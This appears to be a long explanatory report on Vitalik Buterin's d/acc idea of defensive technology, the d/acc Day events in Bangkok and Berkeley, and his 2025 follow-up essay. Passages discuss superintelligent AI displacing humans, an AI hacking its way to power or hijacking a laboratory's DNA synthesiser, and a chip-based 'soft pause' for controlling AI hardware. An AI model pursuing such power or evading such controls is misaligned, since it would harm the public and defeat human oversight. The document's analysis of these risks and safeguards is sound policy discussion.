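# d/acc Day: The Events Built Around Vitalik Buterin's Idea of Defensive Technology

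## What d/acc means and how it came to have an event, 2023 to early November 2024

d/acc Day is a series of one-day programmes of short talks about technologies that protect people without concentrating power. The idea comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, which is a blockchain: a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so that no single company controls it. Buterin coined the name "d/acc" in an essay in November 2023. The first event took place in Bangkok on 14 November 2024, under the name d/acc Discovery Day, inside the Ethereum Foundation's large conference, Devcon. Others followed in Berkeley, Taipei, Singapore and Buenos Aires during 2025. Their subjects run from vaccines and computer security to fact-checking and brain-computer interfaces, which is a puzzling list until one knows the essay.

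### The argument of the essay

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a "techno-optimist manifesto", which called for renewed enthusiasm about technology and about markets as the way to build it. Fortune (2023) presented Buterin's 10,000-word essay, *My techno-optimism*, as a response. Buterin (2023) conceded most of Andreessen's case. He argued that delaying technology is very harmful, because on a chart of life expectancy over the past century both world wars and the Spanish flu are visible but small compared with the upward trend.

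Buterin disagrees about direction, arguing that the profit motive alone leads the world to build too much of some things and too little of others. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became cheap because decades of worry about the climate led engineers, companies and governments to work on them.

This sets him apart from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that gained ground in 2023 and wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Buterin shares its followers' impatience with slow drug regulators. He is much less comfortable with their enthusiasm for weapons, which he thinks depends on trusting that the dominant military power will reliably be one of the good guys. He also considers AI a special case, for reasons explained below.

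Buterin is also uneasy, on political grounds, with the people who want to slow down. Many plans for averting catastrophe give a small group great and opaque power and trust it to behave. He cites OpenAI, whose five-person board had tried that same month to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, on grounds it would not explain, and whose staff had sided with Altman. Buterin wants a way to handle dangerous technology that doesn't need such a board.

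The "d" in his answer stands for defence, decentralization, democracy and differential, of which defence matters most. Buterin wants people to speed up technologies that make it easier to resist harm rather than inflict it, especially those that work without a large central protector. Besides saving lives, he gives two reasons. The first is that Switzerland was able to have a very decentralized government partly because its mountains made it hard to invade, though this is a handpicked case and proves little. The second, better reason is that people who can protect themselves have less cause to control each other. Faster vaccines reduce the pressure to go after people who spread disease, and good personal tools for blocking and filtering lead to fewer fights over censorship.

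Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, already had the term "differential technology development" for favouring protective technologies over dangerous ones. Buterin describes d/acc as a re-branding of that idea with more stress on liberal and democratic values, and admits that some technologies are hard to classify. He mainly added a coalition of supporters. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, observed that the essay combines ideas often thought to be in tension. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2024, thought it might be the only thing that both Andreessen and a prominent account warning of AI extinction had ever shared approvingly. Wiblin also offered the cynical explanation that everyone liked it because it never chose a side. Buterin replied that "faster or slower" is only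 one lever, and that he could do more good by telling people who want to build things what to build.

### Four kinds of defence

Buterin divides defensive technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits. He divides the world of atoms by size, into large-scale physical defence and biology, and the world of bits by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. He calls it cyber defence when they agree easily, as with a hacker emptying someone's account, and info defence when they don't, as with misinformation.

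On large-scale physical defence, Buterin mentions missile shields only briefly and focuses on resilience. He argues that most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than blast or radiation, so equipment that lets a town manage on its own would save many lives, and it is hard to turn into a weapon. His example is Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected during the war.

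The biological example is clean indoor air. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin imagined a deliberately released virus that kills 45% of those who catch it and has an R0 of 18, meaning that each case infects 18 others in a population with no protection. Filters or ultraviolet lamps could cut the time a virus particle lingers in a room from about an hour to about a minute, and he guessed that this might bring R0 down to nine or lower. An R0 of nine would still be catastrophic, so the plan also includes early detection through wastewater beforehand and quick, locally made vaccines afterward. Buterin was already funding open-source work on airborne disease through Balvi, a fund that grew out of a windfall of dog-themed cryptocurrency in 2021.

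The central tool for cyber defence is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a passport carries a digital signature from the government. Its holder can use a zero-knowledge proof of that signature to show a website that they are a unique citizen of some country, without revealing which citizen. The website can then keep out a spammer with a million fake accounts. By the time of the essay, thousands of people had used Zupass, an application based on zero-knowledge proofs, for their tickets to Devconnect, the Ethereum Foundation's other large conference.

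Info defence is harder, since any authority that rules on truth is itself a concentration of power. Buterin's favourite answer is Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users write corrections to posts and vote on each other's corrections. As he explained to 80,000 Hours, the algorithm scores every note for helpfulness and polarity, and every user for friendliness and polarity, choosing the values that best reproduce the whole record of votes. Polarity accounts for the votes that people cast for their own side, and helpfulness for what remains. X displays the notes that score high on helpfulness, whereas a simple majority vote would favour the bigger political camp. One such note corrected a post in which the novelist Stephen King gave a monthly figure for COVID deaths as a daily one. The system's weakness is that notes can be slow to appear. During the war in Gaza,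 they often came a day late, when readers had already made up their minds.

Buterin admits that the word "defence" doesn't quite fit some of this. Tools that help a community find what its factions agree on do not defend it against anybody, and he suggests calling progress on them "democracy acceleration".

### Superintelligent AI and the case for merging

None of the four kinds settles what to do about AI that far exceeds human ability. Buterin puts such AI in a different class from the printing press or the telephone because it would be a new type of mind that could displace humans as the planet's leading species. In 2023 he put the chance of a terrible outcome, such as extinction, at around 10%, and by the 80,000 Hours interview his estimate was 8 or 9%.

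Buterin considers two standard plans and finds both inadequate. One is to hand the most advanced AI to a single international body. He ran nine small online polls asking whether people would rather see AI delayed for ten years or monopolised by a named group. The majority chose delay every time, by at least two to one in seven of the polls. The respondents were presumably people who follow Buterin, so this is weak evidence about the public, but the results fit his point that no one trusts any particular institution with the job. He also wondered whether a ban on extremely advanced AI research might be more popular than licensing it to a few firms.

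The other plan is what he calls "polytheistic" AI, in which many groups own many systems and none dominates. Ethereum has tried for years to keep power spread out, and the share of its network running the most popular software fell from above 70% to under 45% only because people kept working at it. A balance would be harder to keep with AI. If all systems grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between the leader and the rest stays fixed. But if they grow faster than exponentially, because better AI speeds up the making of better AI, a small lead widens until nobody can catch up. Even if the balance held, humans would still live as something like pets among much smarter machines.

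So Buterin prefers a third path, in which people become part of the superintelligence. It starts with image editors in which a person and an AI take turns revising a picture. The next step is brain-computer interfaces, which connect the brain directly to a machine and would shorten the exchange between the two from seconds to milliseconds. The last step is running human minds on computers. He hopes that human feedback at every step would make an AI less likely to go badly wrong on its own, and he likes that the plan gives developers something to do besides stop. Because these devices would read people's thoughts, he wants an open-source movement to lead their development. This is why the d/acc events include talks on neurotechnology as well as vaccines.

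Wiblin called the plan a false hope. He argued that dangerous AI might well arrive long before good brain interfaces, and that even if it didn't, including a human in the system might not improve it, just as building a bird into an aeroplane wouldn't make it faster. Buterin answered that intelligence is less like flight than it seems because it depends on understanding people, and that developers already build AI from text and video made by humans. That may be true for now, but he conceded that competition could later push the human part out. Preventing that would take an authority able to ban purely artificial minds, which is close to what he set out to avoid.

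### Does AI favour attack?

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin relayed the most serious doubt, which came from the computer scientist Wei Dai. Dai argued that advanced AI would be a better scientist than any human, so it would speed up every field of research at once. Defence would have to come out ahead in all of them, because some will favour the attacker and a single one may be enough to cause human extinction.

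Buterin replied that strength in one field can make up for weakness in another. Cannons defeated castles, for example, but it is not clear that war as a whole favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. He also argued that the final state of technology may be reasonably good for defenders, even though sudden jumps on the way there upset old balances of power and tempt people to take advantage. He did not claim to know how much room for error the world has, and he left open that some sectors might have to slow down.

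The cannon example does not really answer Dai's point, because people survived the fall of the castles and could build better walls, while Dai was talking about a loss that leaves no survivors. Secure software also does not stop an airborne virus. Buterin made a stronger, narrower claim that fixing computer security would rule out the disaster scenarios in which an AI hacks its way to power. He expects defenders to win eventually in computer security because, if everyone has a perfect bug-finding program, developers will run it before they release their code. Wiblin doubted that this applies to biology, because people can patch a program in minutes but cannot patch a human body. Buterin replied that air purification might limit how far any pathogen spreads, but he had no such answer for weapons beyond biology.

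Critics also asked who would pay for this work, and what use a fifty-year programme would be if superintelligent AI were five years away. Buterin said his own expectations ranged from five years to five hundred, so work on every timescale made sense. He was more worried that people would relabel their existing work as d/acc. He told Wiblin that when he publishes a vision within Ethereum, the result is about 10% changed behaviour and 90% people redescribing what they were already doing.

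### From an essay to a date in the calendar

Before the interview came out, the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First had opened a defensive technology programme inspired by the essay. According to 80,000 Hours, founders received living expenses for twelve weeks, and the incubator received an option to invest $250,000 in each company.

During 2024 Buterin announced a "d/acc discovery day". On 1 October the Devcon team listed it among the conference's community-led sessions in the Ethereum Foundation's *Six weeks until Devcon SEA in Bangkok* (2024). These sessions were half-day or full-day programmes that community members curated in a room of their own at the venue. A Devcon ticket covered entry, so the organisers did not have to find a hall or sell tickets, and they could expect an audience made up largely of people who had come for Ethereum.

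Devcon's *d/acc Discovery Day*, a page from before the event, credited the organisation to Buterin, Vincent Weisser and two people given only as Tim and Juan. It had seven themes:

- d/acc in general
- cryptocurrency technology as a means of security
- "public epistemics", meaning tools that help large groups work out what is true
- defence against pandemics
- neurotechnology and longevity
- physical resilience
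- decentralised AI

The topics include all four kinds of defence from the essay and the two subjects that come out of its discussion of superintelligence. The first confirmed speakers were Buterin, Juan Benet of the technology company Protocol Labs, Jay Baxter of Community Notes, Emad Mostaque of Schelling AI, and someone identified as Shayne from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) later called the Bangkok day the first significant d/acc event.

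An earlier gathering, a d/acc week called Alt+'24, ran from 4 to 8 November 2024 in Chiang Mai, in northern Thailand. Its host was Edge City Lanna, a temporary community that met there from 10 October to 10 November. The week was an unconference, in which participants supply much of the programme themselves, and the organisers deliberately kept the official schedule thin. The daily themes were, in order, vision, identity, neurotechnology, biological defence and alignment. Talks and panels filled the daytime, with salons at a shared house in the evening. The week was due to end with presentations and an open discussion of what it had produced.

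The organisers of Alt+'24 marked six people as confirmed:

- Vitalik Buterin
- Kitty Jenny, a director at Rarimo
- Puja Ohlhaver of the Plurality Institute
- a contributor to Protocol Guild who goes by Cheeky Gorilla
- Tristan Roberts
- Tomasz Stanczak, founder and chief executive of the Ethereum software company Nethermind

They kept a separate list of "potential" speakers and contributors, which doesn't show that anyone on it came. Edge City Lanna's *Programming Preview* doesn't show who came either. It listed Justin Drake, Venkatesh Rao, Tim Beiko and Will Papper alongside Buterin for 3 to 10 November, but those names covered everything in the village that week, including blockchain engineering sessions and a hackathon. Devcon opened in Bangkok on 12 November, and the Ethereum Foundation expected people from the Chiang Mai gatherings to travel down together.

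## The first d/acc Day: Bangkok, 14 November 2024

d/acc Discovery Day ran from 10:00 to 18:50 on the third day of Devcon, in a side room called Breakout 3. The main conference site, Devcon's *Infinite Garden leading to Southeast Asia*, credited it only to the "D/ACC Community" and listed none of the four organisers named on the event page. Juan Benet was on the programme and may be the organiser whom the event page lists only as Juan.

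The organisers finalised the programme late. Devcon's *Schedule changes* (2024) dates the list of individual talks to 8 November, six days before the event. On 13 November the organisers added a talk on whole brain emulation and one on "social tech" from Switzerland, and dropped one on reviewing. On the day, they lost a talk about private phone software, which left a fifteen-minute gap in the afternoon. Shayne of Polymarket, who was confirmed early as a speaker, is not on the final list.

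That list has 36 sessions and 445 scheduled minutes. It probably reflects the day fairly well, since the recordings of the opening, the closing panel and several talks are within about two minutes of their scheduled lengths. Devcon did not sort the talks by field, so the grouping below is this report's own, and a few talks could fit in other groups.

| Field | Sessions | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | 9 | 125 |
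| Identity and money | 5 | 60 |
| Opening and closing discussion | 3 | 60 |
| Digital and hardware security | 4 | 55 |
| Neurotechnology and longevity | 6 | 50 |
| Public epistemics | 4 | 45 |
| Decentralized AI | 2 | 20 |
| Disaster and wartime resilience | 2 | 20 |
| Other social technology | 1 | 10 |

Biology took more than a quarter of the time, which fits Buterin's existing funding of the field. AI got surprisingly little time, given how much of the original essay is about it. Two talks counted under other headings also dealt with AI risk, and including them brings AI's total to 48 minutes.

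### Who pays, and what to copy from the brain

After Buterin's ten-minute talk, Eli Dourado, chief economist at the Abundance Institute, spoke about the private provision of public goods. Markets tend to undersupply public goods because people benefit from them whether or not they pay. Buterin's essay had given the example of the ozone layer, which governments protected through a treaty. In *The political economy of d/acc*, Dourado (2024) pointed out that private parties have supplied many public goods throughout economic history. He proposed searching those cases for tools that could reduce AI risk without subjecting people to centralized control.

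The textbook case, which Dourado may or may not have used, is the English lighthouse. Private owners built some lighthouses and lived off fees that ships paid in port. But the Crown granted them the right to collect those fees, so even this example involved government.

AI also differs from a lighthouse. One lighthouse serves every passing ship, so a single rich or well-organised group can provide it. But if the danger from AI comes from whichever developer is least careful, paying ninety-nine out of a hundred developers to be careful may not reduce it much. Private provision therefore looks more promising for the things d/acc wants people to build, such as air filters and vaccines, than for getting every AI developer to hold back.

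Six talks on neurotechnology and longevity followed, none longer than twelve minutes. Benet introduced the field, Milan Cvitkovic had the longest slot, and Nathan Cheng presented a "technical plan to solve aging" in seven minutes. Patrick Mineault of the Amaranth Foundation had eight minutes for "NeuroAI for AI safety", which is also the title of a long research roadmap he published that month with fourteen co-authors.

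Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, start from the fact that humans are the only agents known to have general intelligence. People mostly cope with unfamiliar situations, explore without getting themselves killed, work out what a speaker meant, and cooperate. If these habits come from the brain's structure and the way it learns, engineers may be able to copy some of them. The roadmap sorts the possible benefits under three headings from a 2018 DeepMind framework:

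- robustness, meaning safe behaviour when the input is unexpected
- specification, meaning that the system does what people meant and not just what they literally asked for
- assurance, meaning that people can check that the system works as intended

One of the eight proposals the roadmap evaluates concerns vision. Image-recognition software can mistake one object for another after changes to a picture that a person would hardly notice. Researchers would record how neurons in a visual system respond to many images, then train a computer model, called a "sensory digital twin", to predict those responses. They would then analyze how the twin works to find out what makes biological vision harder to fool, and build that feature into an AI system. A much more ambitious proposal is to simulate whole brains in physical detail, which Mineault and colleagues expect to be many years away and very inefficient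 to run.

In the roadmap, Mineault and colleagues acknowledge the obvious objection that humans are not especially safe, since people wage war, favour their own group and are easy to manipulate. They propose copying only selected properties, such as robust perception and the ability to cooperate. That is sensible, but it requires knowing which properties can be separated from the rest, and they admit that it is very hard to predict which properties of the brain are critical for safety. Many of the proposals existed only as white papers, blog posts and short presentations.

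One practical advantage of this approach over Buterin's hope of merging people with machines is that nobody has to wear an implant. But Wiblin's objection that advanced AI may well arrive first applies equally to both.

### Proving a fact with a passport

The next hour was about identity and money, and most of it concerned "proof of personhood", which means showing that an account belongs to a distinct human being. Remco Bloemen presented Worldcoin's biometric method. Martin Köppelmann spoke about Circles, under the title "resilient money". Lasha Antadze, a co-founder of Rarimo who was listed only as Lasha, covered passports. He had earlier worked with government electronic identity systems, according to the cryptography podcast Zero Knowledge.

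Antadze's subject, according to Devcon's *Putting Identities On-Chain (Passport ZKP)* (2024), was a registry on a blockchain in which people issue their own identities and control their own data. Suppose someone wants to show a website that they are over eighteen. In outline, a passport proof works like this:

1. The holder's phone reads the chip in the passport. The chip carries the name, birth date and nationality, along with a digital signature from the issuing state. If anyone changes a digit of the birth date, the signature no longer matches.
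2. The phone computes a zero-knowledge proof of the statement "I have passport data with a valid signature from a recognised state, and the birth date in it is more than eighteen years ago."
3. The phone sends the proof and keeps the data. The recipient can check the proof without learning the name, the nationality or even the exact birthday.
4. To stop people from opening several accounts, the phone also sends a code that it computes from a secret and the name of the website. The same person always produces the same code for the same site, so a second account shows up. Two different sites receive different codes and cannot match them.

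Systems of this kind usually enforce uniqueness through the last step. Rarimo also offers a uniqueness check, and keeps the scanning and biometric verification on the user's device. Civic, an identity company that interviewed Antadze, mentioned voting as another use, since people could prove they are eligible without disclosing anything else about themselves.

The registry has no central authority, as Devcon's abstract says, but all the trust in it comes from governments. A state that wanted extra votes could issue passports to people who don't exist, and someone with two nationalities can hold two genuine passports. *What we think about Proof of personhood based on biometrics passports* also raises a privacy problem. If an app stores data that leads back to a passport, the issuing government may be able to obtain that data by law or by force. It would then learn which app a citizen used,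 which is worse than learning only that the citizen had registered somewhere.

People without passports are left out altogether. That afternoon, in another room at Devcon, Muhammad Noor spoke about decentralized identity for the Rohingya, most of whom are stateless.

Buterin, Bloemen, Köppelmann, Antadze and a fifth speaker, Puja, then had twenty minutes to discuss proof of personhood. None of this was new to Devcon. Bloemen had spoken on the subject two days earlier, and on the 13th another team had presented its own passport proofs in Devcon's *ZKpassport* (2024). Buterin had worried about people relabelling their existing work as d/acc, and that worry seems most justified for the identity hour, although his essay had named these tools as defensive technology.

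### Notes that opponents agree on, and bets on policy

Jay Baxter, who led the original work on the algorithm behind Community Notes, had a ten-minute slot just before lunch. A note now needs the approval of users who typically disagree with each other (Baxter 2024, *Community Notes*). In the 2021 pilot, it only needed 84% of its raters to call it helpful, according to *The Making of Community Notes*, by Baxter, Coleman and colleagues.

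The 84% rule is flawed because a political camp can approve any note it likes if it is large enough. For example, if 900 raters belong to one camp and 100 to the other, the bigger camp has 90% of the votes.

Now count a "helpful" vote as +1 and an "unhelpful" vote as −1. Give each member of the big camp a polarity of +1 and each member of the small camp −1. Leaving aside that some raters are more generous than others, the algorithm predicts each vote as

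$$\text{vote} = \text{note's helpfulness} + (\text{rater's polarity} \times \text{note's polarity}).$$

If only the big camp likes a note, a helpfulness of 0 and a polarity of 1 reproduce all thousand votes exactly, because 0 + (1 × 1) = 1 and 0 + (−1 × 1) = −1. If both camps like a note, a helpfulness of 1 and a polarity of 0 fit the votes. Only the second note scores high on helpfulness, and it would do so whether the big camp had 900 members or 9,000.

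The algorithm infers people's polarity from how they rated earlier notes rather than from preassigned camps, so the dividing line need not be left against right. Baxter also valued the method because it resists manipulation. With the code and data public, a simple vote count would be easy to game.

Some accurate notes never appear, because X shows a note only when raters who usually disagree agree on it. Keith Coleman, who runs the product, defends this by arguing that a correct note will not inform the half of readers who consider it biased, and may damage their trust in other notes. Baxter adds that polarized subjects can produce better notes, because a note has to be very accurate to win over both sides. These are the team's own claims about its product, and agreement does not guarantee accuracy, since a note that repeats a mistake both sides share would still pass.

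The system's other weakness is that it is slow. To address this, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), which Baxter co-wrote, suggests letting language models write notes alongside people, while humans still decide which ones to show.

The economist Robin Hanson followed with a different way to settle arguments. He had promoted betting markets as a source of neutral estimates for 35 years, and he said substantial trials, using cryptocurrency, had begun only in the past year. In *Public epistemics and futarchy*, Hanson (2024) described how such markets might lead to "futarchy", his name for government by betting market. Voters choose a measure of how well things are going, such as average income, and traders bet on its value if a proposal passes and if it fails. The proposal passes if the market forecast of income is higher with it than without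 it. Bets on the option that isn't taken are cancelled.

Those prices can be misleading, which is a well-known problem. If a government cuts taxes only when the economy is already doing well, income will be high in the years it does so, and traders will price that in. The market would then favour the tax cut even if it had no effect. Hanson stayed for a fifteen-minute panel on prediction markets, which followed a five-minute talk on AI agents that trade in them.

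### Biology after lunch

Buterin opened the afternoon with a ten-minute talk on a strategy for biosafety. Alina Chan, a molecular biologist at the Broad Institute, spoke next on "The challenges of leaving laboratory outbreaks to scientists". Chan is best known for arguing that COVID-19 probably began with a laboratory accident in Wuhan. Many virologists disagree, and point out that the earliest known cases cluster around a market that sold live animals. People on Chan's side answer that investigators found cases near the market because they looked for them there. At the time of the talk, nobody had produced an infected animal or a laboratory record that would settle the matter. The case for safer laboratories doesn't depend on how COVID-19 began, since SARS escaped from a laboratory in Beijing in 2004.

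Raina MacIntyre then spoke on "unnatural" pandemics as an existential threat, after which the programme turned to devices. Tom Cirrito runs Varro, a St. Louis company that makes a sensor to detect pathogens in breath and indoor air. Cirrito (2024), in *Going from Alzheimer's to Pandemics*, described it as faster, cheaper and more sensitive than existing tests. The sensor, called a micro-immunoelectrode, is slightly larger than the chip on a bank card. In devices of this type, antibodies on an electrode's surface bind to a particular virus, which changes an electrical signal. With different antibodies, the same chip can detect something else. Varro's first two products are breath tests for influenza A and B, RSV and COVID-19.

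The company is also giving the design away. St. Louis Magazine's *How Varro plans to make money while giving away its pathogen-detecting breakthroughs* reports that Cirrito was sceptical about this, and that his team considered it only because an investment from Buterin depended on it. The company got $20 million without giving up any shares, on condition that it went open source. It has promised not to enforce its patents, and anyone may build on its designs if they share the result on the same terms. Varro hopes to make money by manufacturing the sensors for everyone else.

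The magazine consulted an open-source lawyer, who warned that "open source is not a business model", and it is not yet clear whether Varro's plan works. But d/acc clearly changed what Varro did. The change came from Buterin's money rather than the event, because Cirrito's abstract for Bangkok had already promised an open-source platform.

After Louis Goessling's talk on clean air, Phillip Buckhaults, a cancer researcher at the University of South Carolina, had a fifteen-minute slot titled "What's In Your Dose?" In 2023 he told a state senate committee that he had found DNA fragments left over from manufacturing in vials of Pfizer's COVID vaccine. He thought the fragments might in theory insert into the DNA of human cells, and he wanted researchers to test vaccinated people for this. The US Food and Drug Administration has responded that the leftover DNA is within its limits and that very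 wide use of the vaccines has revealed no safety problem from it. The title of his talk suggests that he returned to the subject in Bangkok.

Soham Sankaran, the founder of the Indian company PopVax, spoke next and offered a kind of constructive answer to such doubts. PopVax develops mRNA vaccines, which give the body's cells temporary instructions for making a protein so that the immune system learns to recognise it. The company uses software to help design the protein. In *Verifiable Open Source Vaccines to Save Millions of Lives*, Sankaran (2024) named two obstacles to vaccines against hepatitis C, Strep A and tuberculosis. Large drug companies aren't interested in developing them, and growing distrust may keep people from taking them. He proposed cutting costs sharply by developing vaccines in India, and making the vaccines "verifiable" by developing them far more openly.

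In principle, the maker could publish the exact sequence of the RNA and the way it produces the vaccine, and an independent laboratory could sequence the RNA in a vial and check that it matches. The laboratory could also look for contaminants, which is roughly what Buckhaults did. Most people cannot sequence RNA, so they would still have to trust somebody, but they could choose whom. These checks would not show whether a vaccine is safe or effective, which takes clinical trials. In March 2026 Live Bitcoin News reported that PopVax's open-source COVID vaccine, PVX-001, had reached the stage of producing trial batches, with Buterin's backing. Sankaran expected vaccines for hepatitis C, tuberculosis, Strep A and malaria to enter trials by 2027.

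### The last two and a half hours

After a short break, the security talks covered trustworthy chips, a phone with its own operating system, advanced cryptography, and a community project for reporting scams in Thailand. The late Swiss addition on "social tech" followed.

Emad Mostaque and Vincent Weisser then had ten minutes each on AI. Mostaque's talk was titled "Open + Decentralized AI" and Weisser's "A d/acc vision for decentralized ai". Open and decentralized AI usually means publishing a model's trained parameters, so that anyone can run it, and training and running models on computers that belong to many people, so that no single company can switch them off or decide who may use them. Both practices spread power, which is half of d/acc's aim. They do less for the other half, defense, because an attacker can also download an open model, and nobody can recall it afterwards. Buterin had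 doubted in his essay that a balance among many AI systems would last.

Talks on physical resilience, one of the four kinds of defence in the essay, did not start until six o'clock. Rev Miller had ten minutes to speak on cryptocurrency in wartime Ukraine, and David Denkenberger and a co-speaker had ten on how to survive global catastrophes.

Buterin, Hanson and Dourado's *d/acc closing panel* (2024) ended the programme, and its recording runs just over 31 minutes. Devcon described the panel with the same general paragraph it used for Buterin's opening talk, so the description doesn't cover what the three said or whether they disagreed. The choice of panellists is a little odd, because Dourado has a doctorate in economics from George Mason University, where Hanson teaches, and nobody on the panel came from biology, which had filled most of the afternoon. The organisers set aside the next eighty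 minutes for mingling.

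## Buterin's review of d/acc and the events in Berkeley and Taipei, early 2025

On 5 January 2025, seven weeks after the Bangkok event, Buterin published "d/acc: one year later". As an organiser of the event, he was pleased with how it had gone, and wrote that people from very different fields had taken a real interest in each other's work. He criticised some of the idea's supporters, though. He said that many enthusiasts for decentralized AI paid too little attention to defence, and that a few people called themselves d/acc while describing their focus as "OFFENSE". If attack is easy, he argued, spreading power out leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody taking over permanently by offering protection.

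The criticism Buterin found most compelling was the familiar one that superintelligence might arrive before the defences do. People who work on AI safety concluded that someone also has to slow down dangerous AI work. Buterin admitted that his first essay had no specific plan for doing so, and set out what he would support if superintelligence were five years away.

### Liability and the pause button

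Buterin was wary of most regulation because rules written for current technology can become outdated. His example was SB 1047, a California bill that the governor had vetoed the previous September. It would have required safety tests for models that cost over $100 million to train. Then the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model close to the state of the art for about $6 million, although that figure excludes earlier research and experiments. Buterin also expected governments to exempt their own armed forces, which he considered the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

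His first proposal is legal liability, under which people whose AI causes damage can be sued for it. He considers four possible defendants:

- Users decide what the AI does, so suing them puts the pressure in the right place. It would favour tools that follow a person's intentions over systems that act on their own. But many users could not pay for a catastrophe.
- Deployers, who offer a model as a service, usually have more money. This doesn't work well for open models that people run themselves.
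- Developers also have money and influence over safety, but they may not control what others do with an open model.
- Owners of equipment that an AI hijacks would pay if it used their machines to do catastrophic harm. A laboratory would then have a strong reason to secure its DNA synthesiser.

The last idea is the most original and the closest to d/acc, since it would give people across the economy a reason to build defences. It would also punish the victims of a break-in, including small organisations that cannot afford good security. Any liability deters only people who expect courts to still exist afterwards. Liability may still help with the worst disasters if the precautions against smaller ones also work against them.

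Buterin's second proposal, for use if liability is too weak, is a global "soft pause". It would cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Simple versions would require owners to register their AI hardware and let inspectors verify where it is. He also sketched a cryptographic version:

1. Manufacturers put a trusted chip in industrial AI hardware and leave consumer devices alone.
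2. Every week, three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, sign a message that allows the hardware to run.
3. The chip looks for all three signatures, and the machine stops if one is missing.
4. The message does not name a machine, so signatures that work for one machine work for all of them.

The fourth step makes it hard to exempt an army. The signers could still secretly give the signatures to a favoured data centre, which is presumably why Buterin suggests that the chip might also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures are public on a blockchain.

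Since all three bodies have to sign, any one of them could stop most of the world's AI. That is a lot of power for institutions that respondents to Buterin's own polls did not trust with AI. The design limits this power, because a body can only stop everyone at once and gains no AI of its own. Buterin prefers this design to a plan by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the United States to win the race and then impose limits on China. Timing is a bigger problem, because the chips would go into new hardware and the button would have little effect until owners had replaced most of their old hardware.

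Buterin calls both proposals stopgaps, because whatever runs on a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. He guesses that one year in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacent work, and he would use that year to develop d/acc's defences.

### Paying for open work

Those defences need funding, but companies often make money by controlling something that others need, and d/acc tries to remove that kind of control. Buterin had spent years working on ways to fund public goods.

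One of them is quadratic funding. People donate to projects they like, and a central pool tops up the donations so that a project with donations $c_1, c_2, \dots, c_n$ receives

$$\left(\sqrt{c_1} + \sqrt{c_2} + \dots + \sqrt{c_n}\right)^2.$$

A project that gets $1 from each of a hundred people receives $10,000, while a project that gets $100 from one person receives only $100. In practice, organisers scale the payments down to fit the pool. The formula favours projects with broad support, but anyone can exploit it by splitting $100 among a hundred fake accounts, which is one reason Ethereum developers care so much about proof of personhood. Buterin himself complains that the funding becomes a popularity contest in which projects have to campaign and the obscure software that everything else depends on gets nothing.

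In his newer proposal, "deep funding", jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much. This is easier than estimating what a project is worth to humanity, because such estimates may barely reflect scale. In a well-known study, people offered to pay roughly $80 to save birds whether there were 2,000 or 200,000 of them. The jurors' answers form a network along which money can flow. If a library accounts for 30% of an app's success, it gets 30% of the app's money, and some of that goes to whatever the library depends on.

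There are far too many such questions for a jury, so anyone may enter an AI model that answers all of them. The jurors answer a small random sample, and the final result is the weighted mix of models that best fits their answers. An entrant who wants to favour a friend's project can't tell which answers the jury will check. But neither method raises the money to be given out.

### Berkeley, 13 March 2025

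The next event was at the University of California, Berkeley, during a week of Ethereum gatherings around San Francisco. Its co-host was Berkeley RDI, the university's Center for Responsible Decentralized Intelligence. MATS's *Dawn Song*, a profile on the site of an AI safety training programme, describes its director as the most cited scholar in computer security. The agenda in Crypto Events' *d/acc day @ UC Berkeley* (2025) has six hours of talks and panels, which fall into these blocks:

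| Start | Block | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Buterin and others on d/acc itself | 50 |
| 10:50 | Biology and medicine | 60 |
| 13:00 | Public epistemics | 30 |
| 13:30 | Secure hardware and cryptography | 40 |
| 14:10 | AI | 80 |
| 15:30 | Neurotechnology | 50 |
| 16:20 | Robots and open hardware | 30 |
| 16:50 | Closing panel | 20 |

AI took up more than a fifth of the programme, compared with less than a twentieth in Bangkok. (One twenty-minute slot in the AI block has a speaker but no title.) The programme no longer covered disaster resilience. Cirrito, Sankaran, Baxter, Weisser and Benet all returned. The inclusion of robots is harder to explain, because an open-source humanoid robot spreads power but isn't obviously defensive. Buterin had complained in January about versions of d/acc that spread power without being defensive.

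Other talks fit an argument from Buterin's essay that the same technologies often help people both survive and thrive. For instance, Amy Proal spoke on chronic disease and aging. Buterin had pointed to research on viruses that linger in the body, which may explain long COVID and possibly Alzheimer's disease. Mary Lou Jepsen presented Openwater, whose cheap imaging devices might both treat disease and serve as brain interfaces.

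In *the d/acc conference was great*, a visitor named Chen called Openwater's talk by far the most impressive. The company reported treating cancer in mice and depression in people, though in only twenty patients. In the lobby, Chen discussed germ-killing ultraviolet light with someone showing a COVID detector, and used a beam microscope to etch a microchip. Chen was working on a dating site at the time, so the account gives a little independent support to Buterin's claim that the events interest people in fields other than their own.

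### The argument about open AI

Song, Benet and Buterin spoke on the AI panel. The general counsel of the Decentralized AI Society moderated it. This was probably Nelson Rosario, who had that job according to *Nelson Rosario on Decentralized AI* (2025) and gave the second talk after the panel. Sandbox Labs AI's *Building Responsible Decentralized AI*, an attendee's account, quotes the speakers at length. It quotes Song as recommending "signify construction", which looks like a transcription error, so the other quotations may also be inaccurate.

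Benet said that open development spreads power and reduces the advantage of being first, but also arms attackers. He has spent his career on open-source software, but he leaned towards closed development for superintelligence because he thought full openness risked extinction. He saw serious dangers in closed development too, since a small group could exploit its lead and countries could race each other. He wanted checks at every stage from training to deployment, but doubted that anyone could contain a superhuman system with an internet that already barely works.

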